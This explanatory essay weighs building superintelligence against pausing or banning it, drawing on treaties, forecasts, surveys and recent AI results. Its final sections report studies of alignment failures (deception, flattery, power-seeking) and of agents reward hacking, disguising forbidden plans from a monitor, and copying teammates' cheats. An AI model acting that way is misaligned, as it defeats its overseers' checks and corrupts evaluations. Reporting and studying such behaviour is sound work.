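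However, the chemical drifted to monitoring stations, and manufacturers had substitutes for it. The ozone layer could also withstand five years of cheating, whereas one successful breach could defeat a ban on superintelligence. Still, big data centres can be detected by their size, power use and chip orders. The ozone precedent therefore supports a halt for as long as advanced AI needs such centres, but gets weaker as training moves to smaller machines.

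Gerald Monroe thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that pauses like this were impossible, since many countries built the bomb anyway. Manheim replied that fewer did so than would have without international cooperation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Limiting the number to nine was a success because each additional nuclear power adds to the danger. A treaty that cut the number of superintelligence projects from nine to two would help less, since one misaligned system could be enough to kill everyone. It could still give people more time if the remaining two projects were slower or more careful.

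The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate, thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties normally fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply, as with the Kyoto agreement on climate change. He thought voters might back a ban on frontier AI but would drop it once it interfered with their laptops or handed national sovereignty to the UN. Zach Stein-Perlman told Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly rather end a pause than live under totalitarianism. Both replies weaken Barnett's case that a halt is dangerous, but they support his claim that it would not last. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose plan needs a halt lasting decades.

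Much of the disagreement was over what "pause" meant. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had called for a six-month pause, but Alexander noted that the organisers could find nobody to defend one that short, because companies would take longer than six months to prepare their next big models anyway. Many participants, much like Bostrom, preferred a late pause that lasted no longer than a cautious country's lead over its rivals. But the country would have to know how close the danger was and how long its lead was, and Alexander conceded that it might not know either.

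### Too short or too long

Barnett warned that a pause could not last among competing states, and also that it might last forever. The second warning applies only if a world government forms to enforce the pause, so the two are consistent. But critics cannot give both full weight against the same proposal.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that states stay independent, in which case the halt has a 5% chance of breaking down each year. In the other 10% of cases, a world government takes over enforcement and cuts that yearly chance to 0.1%. The halt then has about a 10% chance of lasting a century, nearly all of it from the world government case. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is under 4%, and its chance of lasting ten thousand is about one in 220,000. Someone who agrees with Alexander that a world government is very unlikely should worry a great deal about an early collapse and very little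 about permanent stagnation. Permanent stagnation would be the greater worry only if the enforcing regime were more stable than any government has ever been.

Alexander gave a counterexample to his own view. Ordinary planning rules have very nearly stopped Californians from building houses, which people a century ago would have thought only a police state could do. Barnett made the same point about nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly changed since 1990 although building a plant is legal. So regulation can hold back a profitable industry for decades without mass surveillance. But these rules apply only in one state or country, and builders elsewhere carried on, so similar rules could end AI development in the United States while it continued in other countries.

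A ban can also remain in force without stopping what it prohibits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. The convention, which is still in force, had no system of inspection. A similar ban on superintelligence would stop careful companies and leave the work to secretive governments. Nora Belrose, who argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would backfire, similarly expected that if some countries did not join a pause, the researchers who cared least about safety would move to laboratories there.

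### Whether a pause would kill the momentum

More recently, wolajacy (2026) argued in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a short pause could become permanent without anyone enforcing it. In wolajacy's account, AI progress comes from cheaper computing and rising investment, and each advance attracts the money for the next. Investors are also easily scared off, so momentum will be hard to regain once it is lost. A pause would then probably bring on an "AI winter", a slump in AI funding, with only cheaper computing left to drive progress. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk, and the present boom may be the best chance humanity will get to develop it.

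AI has been through two such slumps. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field for the British government, which cut most of its support, and American military funders cut theirs at about the same time. Within ten years Japan, Britain and the United States were funding large new programmes. The second slump began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Large-scale investment returned only after 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In the intervening twenty-five years, researchers worked out several of the methods behind the later boom, and the video game industry paid for the chips.

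Two slumps are an even smaller sample than seven moratoriums. Both slumps began because AI had disappointed its backers, whereas a pause today would interrupt a technology that already sells. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and tells investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion. Companies could keep selling existing models during a pause, and investors would know what they stood to gain when it ended. But far more money is at stake now than in 1987, so a crash could also be far larger.

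*Financial costs of an AI pause*, another LessWrong post, considers a two-year halt enforced by an international agency. It argues that money leaving AI would move to the next most attractive industry rather than disappear. That weakens the idea that a pause destroys the means of continuing. It also gives some support to wolajacy's argument, because capital that has gone into factories or power stations elsewhere cannot return quickly.

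Even on wolajacy's account, the result is a delay. Suppose superintelligence needs a hundred times more computing than today's largest training runs, investment doubles every year, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Developers would then reach it in just under five years. If investment were frozen, they would need about seventeen years, and if it fell by 90% and never recovered, about twenty-five. Better methods would shorten all three times. For the delay to become permanent, something else would have to go wrong, such as the collapse of innovation that Hanson expects from falling fertility. A delay of twenty-five years is trivial on the impersonal view, which gives the fear of permanent stagnation most of its force.

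The momentum argument also conflicts with Barnett's. If progress depends on a huge, fragile flow of money, governments can stop it by watching a few companies, without a police state. If small groups will soon be able to build AGI cheaply, a funding slump can't prevent it. Both could be true at different times, if money matters most now and cheap computing matters most later. A halt would then be fairly easy to enforce for the first ten or twenty years and progressively harder after that.

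### Proposals for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. This conditional ban is much like the position of Yudkowsky and Soares. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* welcomes the statement, pointing out that AI has helped to diagnose disease and speed up science without any system that can outthink humanity. That is true, but advocates of superintelligence base their case on gains that nobody has achieved yet.

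Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he expects that a ban would therefore require an official institution to build it, giving a group of governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. He calls this the worst possible way to build it. His objection is strongest if "safe" means proved beyond doubt. Scientists often agree that something is safe enough before trying it at full scale, as they did with recombinant DNA, and they could study weaker AI systems first. But somebody would still have to be allowed to go from the strongest system tested to one far beyond it, and that step would require trust.

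Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence outright. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) used the ozone treaty as a precedent, as Manheim had. In June, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, in *TIME*, urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

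A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain first ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states for a worldwide ban. A British ban alone would stop very little, so its value depends on whether other countries follow. The commentary relies on the claim that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Governments that believe this have good reason to join, but a government that thinks its own laboratories can keep control and its rivals' cannot has a reason to race. The coalition's prospects therefore depend as much on convincing governments that no laboratory can control superintelligence as on diplomacy.

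### Proposals for a pause or a slower pace

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 4, 2026), an essay about AI systems that may soon design their own successors, says it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or pausing AI development. The same passage, reproduced in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Quartz (2026) describes the proposal as a coordinated mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) goes further than the essay, describing Anthropic as having called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

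The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal for a coordinated pause an extremely complex form of arms control, because well-funded laboratories in several countries would all have to agree to stop and be able to check that the others had. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, report that OpenAI had taken a different position the day before Anthropic's essay appeared, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace. Fudan University points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is a reason to scrutinize the company's motives, but a pause that rivals could verify would also bind Anthropic.

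Some researchers think one company could usefully stop first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends this idea against criticism from Alexander. A leading laboratory would halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors. If the attempt failed, the laboratory would lose only part of its lead. Alexander claims that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to simply pausing. Irving replies that a conditional promise would commit them to acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do. A laboratory that stopped first could face the same difficulty, because it would have to judge whether others were following, and its pause could drag on or end on a weak excuse.

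In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes starting with a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then seek an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the group's plan, told Axios that it aims to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

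Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. This distinction has become common since an open letter in August called for "pacing" the frontier. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He proposes principles for legislation, but Lifland quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great and he thinks safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came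 to believe that safe development was impossible.

Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home cannot be enough. That follows if alignment is many years away, but Amodei appears to think it is closer. Karpf objects that the industry should not be policing itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals, but Amodei's company, Anthropic, is ahead in the race he wants to slow and may benefit from a slowdown.

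Companies that slow down together may also break competition law. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to prefer government rules, which they can follow without colluding.

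### Diplomacy about human control

Governments have so far asked for less than any of these campaigners. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. British prime minister Andy Burnham will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to his office. Neither the talks nor the compact would pause AI development or ban superintelligence.

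In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes between the ability to measure how dangerous AI is and the ability to restrain it when necessary. The disclosure and checks that Burnham wants would mostly improve measurement. They could later help with restraint too, because countries that already inspect one another's laboratories would find it easier to verify a pause. A promise of human control does not by itself require any government to stop anything, since any government that builds superintelligence can say that its own people are in charge of it.

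## What forecasts and surveys say about the risks of each path

The case for building superintelligence depends on how transition risk compares with background risk. Inspections and disclosure can show how dangerous a particular AI system is, but nobody can measure either of these broader risks directly, so people rely on forecasts. There are many forecasts for AI, but very few for a world that never builds it.

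### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI and other dangers, from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

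The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

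Those two figures understate transition risk because they allow for nobody building advanced AI this century. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Without that assumption, they had given a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts gave 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, compared with their earlier 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. However, the follow-up question did not specify the cause of extinction, so some of the increase may come from nuclear war and other dangers.

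Hadshar gives no matching figure for a world where AGI never arrives. We can estimate it roughly by subtracting the risk from AI from the total risk, which for the superforecasters leaves about 0.6% by 2100, or 0.008% a year. But the difference between two medians may not equal the median difference, and most of these forecasters were probably picturing a future with AGI.

### Ord's estimates by cause

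In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century. The table shows his estimates alongside the superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | – | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | – | 0.1% |
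| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Other human-made dangers | – | 2% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | – | 3.3% |
| All causes | 1% | 16.7% |

Ord's and the tournament's estimates nearly agree on the risk from nuclear war but differ by a factor of more than 300 on engineered pathogens. Part of the gap comes from their definitions. A pathogen that ended civilisation for good but left 10,000 people alive would count under Ord's definition but not under the tournament's.

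Excluding AI, Ord's risk estimates add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year, close to the rate Stern assumed. At a constant 0.09%, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 735 years. At the superforecasters' 0.008% a year, it would have an even chance of lasting almost 8,700. So the need for a protector looks about twelve times more urgent on Ord's figures than on theirs.

More than half of Ord's 9% comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" categories. The "other" category includes nanotechnology, dystopias and microbes brought back from other planets. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. The essay also points out that Ord's 10% for "unaligned" AI may or may not include deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of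 human control.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how the risks had changed in the years since he wrote *The Precipice*. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because countries were emitting less than the worst projections and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme warming. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. For pandemics, he weighed faster vaccine development against weak public spending and the spread of biotechnology. The leading AI systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents. He thought this was a big change, but he expected people to build agents from them, as companies have since done.

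### Slow and rapid AI progress

The institute has since come closer to comparing the two paths. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked them about two scenarios between May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

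The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' median estimates of the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the slow scenario, they put the chance that AI causes one at 2%. In the rapid scenario, they put it at 10%, and the chance of one from any cause at 15%.

The post gives no total for the slow scenario, but the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the risk in that world to AI. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. Other causes then account for about five percentage points in both scenarios. On this reading, rapid progress roughly doubles the risk of catastrophe this century without reducing the other dangers. This is some evidence against premise 2, that aligned superintelligence would remove most of those dangers. But the experts were averaging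 over good and bad outcomes, so they may still have expected a successful system to protect people. The 7% estimate is also imprecise because it comes from dividing one median by another.

The slow scenario describes progress only up to 2030, so it is not equivalent to a ban. Somebody could still build superintelligence in 2060. It is also hard to separate AI from other causes of catastrophe. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under pathogens.

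The panel's median expert also saw about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

A month later the panel considered the benefits in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. In 2050, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people instead of 1.65 million. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely change in either case.

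Ten extra years is far less than the 1,400 in Bostrom's model. Under his rule for choosing between building now and never building, a person with 40 years left should accept up to a 20% risk of death to gain ten more, compared with 97% in his model. The eight-point rise in catastrophic risk is still below 20%, but many people alive today would die before receiving the full ten years.

### Individual estimates

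AI researchers often state a personal "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Buterin gives 10% and Karnofsky 50%.

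In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Millions of people were shocked, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that prominent figures in AI had given similar numbers for years. Axios explains that people inside AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a safety warning about an aircraft.

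In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for *TIME*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. He says he is "not claiming precision" and gives the figure to show that the most basic disputes about AI safety remain unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them in time, so he wants to pause AI development now.

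Unresolved disputes don't by themselves justify a 50% estimate of extinction risk. Irving says that survival depends on what AI can do, what it is motivated to do and how people act. If extinction required all three to go wrong, and each independently had a 50% chance of doing so, the risk would be 12.5%. For the risk to reach 50%, each would need a probability of about 79%, or the three failures would have to happen together. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more specific would be guessing.

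Scott Alexander is one of the few people to have estimated the risk of both paths. When he summarised the 2023 debate on pausing AI, he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. If nobody ever builds advanced AI, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that within a century people would be dead or their societies would be in a decline like Venezuela's. He considered synthetic biology the most likely cause of death, and expected stagnation, authoritarian rule and falling fertility to cause the decline.

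Alexander's 20% covers only destruction by AI, while his 50% also includes decline like Venezuela's. Venezuela's crisis has been severe, but most Venezuelans survived it and the country may recover. Assuming successful AI would remove the other dangers, Alexander's numbers support building it only if at least two fifths of the 50% would be as bad as destruction by AI. If four fifths of the 50% is instead decline from which people could recover, the chance of destruction without AI is 10%, half the chance with it. The 20% also leaves out futures in which AI doesn't destroy humanity but helps a dictator, so he counts decline only in the case without AI. He did not think his numbers supported racing ahead, because he thought short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds that AI turns out well while adding only modestly to the risk of social collapse.

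### Surveys of researchers and the public

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

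The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend a talk about extinction are more worried than most, so this result is weak evidence of what people in general think. Researchers are a self-selected group too, because people who thought AI was very likely to kill everyone might avoid working on it.

Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Their low estimates of existential risk might rise if they learned more, or they might examine the arguments and reject them.

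Public polls rarely distinguish support for a delay from support for a permanent ban. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Torres, who wants a permanent ban, and Yudkowsky, who would regret one, could both agree with that statement. The poll shows wide support for caution, but it doesn't measure how many people think humanity can do without superintelligence.

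Survey respondents also picture different technologies when they answer. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Someone who doubts that AI will soon make great discoveries has less reason either to fear a ban on it or to want one.

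The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in LEAP's spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The question covered AI in general, so a person could answer "positive" with better medical software in mind and still want to ban superintelligence.

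### How wording and track records limit the numbers

Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. One reader of the tournament's report noticed that when the organisers asked members of the public for odds rather than percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude, which is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but the tournament did not test this.

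Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at no more than 1%, even with rapid progress. The two panels almost certainly had different events in mind. Superforecasters can also seem to contradict one another. In *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*, a group of them gave a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100, the same chance that the tournament's superforecasters gave to extinction from all causes combined.

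LEAP has also had trouble with wording. It once asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as the chances of slow or rapid progress, then corrected its report. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why a forecast of the panel's judgment differs from the probability of an outcome. For example, someone who is 60% sure that progress will be slow might predict that 95% of the panel will eventually say it was.

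The tournament's forecasts also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement have long worried about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out before the end.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, but the tournament's shorter-term forecasts offer a partial test of the forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than assuming that current trends would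 continue. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not associated with any particular view about extinction. The underestimates of AI progress are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than the superforecasters did, but they don't show how likely those systems are to kill people.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discuss the risks for eight weeks, but the two groups remained far apart. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

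Over a thousand years, however, the groups nearly agreed, with the worried group giving a 40% chance and the sceptics 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. So a low estimate of the risk this century doesn't imply that superintelligence would be safe whenever it came.

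### What two pairs of estimates imply

This comparison assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove every other danger, and that without one the background risk would stay constant. It starts with Alexander's estimates and counts all of his 50% as destruction. On these numbers, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century if it builds superintelligence now and a 50% chance if it never does. Building it now gives the better chance of survival over any period longer than 32 years.

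The second pair of estimates combines Irving's 50% risk from AI with Ord's 9% risk per century from everything else. Building now gives a 50% chance of surviving the century, and never building gives 91%. Never building remains safer for about 735 years, but over a million years building is safer even on these estimates, unless people find another way to reduce the background risk.

Delay does well under both pairs of estimates. With Alexander's figures, waiting ten years exposes humanity to a 6.7% risk from other causes, so it improves the overall odds only if it cuts the AI risk from 20% to below 14.3%. With the second pair, cutting the AI risk from 50% to below 49.5% is enough.

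## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

The forecasters had to imagine how powerful AI would behave. The AI systems of the last two years are much weaker than superintelligence, but people can use them to test parts of the case for building it. They provide evidence on whether superintelligence would bring great progress and protection from other dangers (premise 2), and on how hard alignment is, which premise 4 depends on.

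### Mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up research comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. djbinder reports that the most famous of the 32, the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed, was resolved in November by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models.

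People working without AI now solve a small share of major mathematical problems. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports djbinder's finding that AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88 of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026. It estimates that the last six months brought about 25 years' worth of progress, a fiftyfold acceleration. Amodei had forecast a tenfold acceleration for research in general.

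AI has solved so many of the most-discussed problems that it is hard to maintain the suspicion, held by some critics, that it picks off the easier ones. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against other critics' suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which need only a single case to refute a general claim.

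A large release by OpenAI in October shows how often AI fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372. About 63% of those results were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000. Each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much, each full solution cost at most about $17,000 with the failures included.

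A 94% failure rate matters little when attempts are so cheap and mistakes are easy to catch. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Few other fields have such a check, and a computer cannot verify in the same way that a drug is safe or a constitution is wise.

Progress in mathematics also takes time to benefit people outside the field. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, though he has no doubt that some will follow once people understand the ideas. The results also bear on premise 3, because AI achieved them without being superintelligent. This supports Aguirre's view that people can have many of the benefits of AI without building superintelligence. However, general models found these proofs, and Aguirre would stop such models from becoming much more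 capable and autonomous.

### Medicine and the cure for ageing

Medicine is moving much more slowly. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. AJMC, a medical news publisher, reports that the company took 18 months to identify the drug candidate and finished the earliest human tests 30 months after it began looking for a target.

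Researchers then gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses for twelve weeks. Their main measure of benefit was the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Only 18 patients took that dose, so a larger trial has to confirm the result. That trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each. The first patient received the drug in September 2026, and Insilico's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

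If a superintelligence had found the drug in an afternoon, patients would have had it about a year and a half sooner. The trials would have taken just as long, because it takes a year to observe the effects of a year's treatment. A superintelligence might choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail. It might also predict a drug's effects in the body accurately enough for regulators to accept shorter trials, but they would first need to see trials confirm its predictions.

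A cure for ageing might pass its first trial quickly. Suppose that 2% of seventy-year-olds die each year and that a treatment halves that rate. By the usual statistical standards, a trial of about 4,400 people would probably show the benefit within a year. If the treatment cut the death rate by only a tenth, the trial would need about 150,000 people. But Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes that people stay healthy for centuries, and if a treatment starts to cause harm only after twenty years, doctors may not find out until then. So a superintelligence is more likely to produce a series of treatments, each keeping people alive until the next is ready, than one proven cure.

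Such delays weaken Bostrom's case for speed only slightly. If the cure arrived fifteen years after superintelligence, the break-even risk in his simplest model would fall only from 97% to 96%. In the earlier example, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait would still be about nine and a half years, because postponing the launch also postpones the cure. Slow trials are a better argument against premise 3. If testing is what limits medical progress, a superintelligence would improve on current AI by less than its intelligence suggests, at least until somebody finds a faster way to test.

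### Alignment failures that researchers can measure

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could check an AI's solution to alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) avoided that problem by choosing ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery of the user and seeking power. Five AI agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results on a forum. To score above zero, a method had to improve the model's results on every one of three to five tests, and the researchers rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

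The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did better than experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed methods, usually within a working day. The comparison was not quite fair, since the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck.

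Even so, a large part of each problem can remain. In two runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The target models were also far smaller than the model that powered the agents, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable than the people working on it.

Chen and colleagues partly tested that harder case by having one Claude model, Sonnet 5, train an early version of a slightly more capable one, Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could do the same for a much more capable one.

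The results support Bostrom's expectation that safety research will speed up once capable AI can help with it. But agents cannot work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure, such as an AI that conceals its aims from every test. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure.

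### Cheating that spreads

A monitor caught the agents in that study cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score by chance, but a few agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

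Sumer Vaid found that AI agents cheated much more when they could see other agents cheat. Vaid's paper, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

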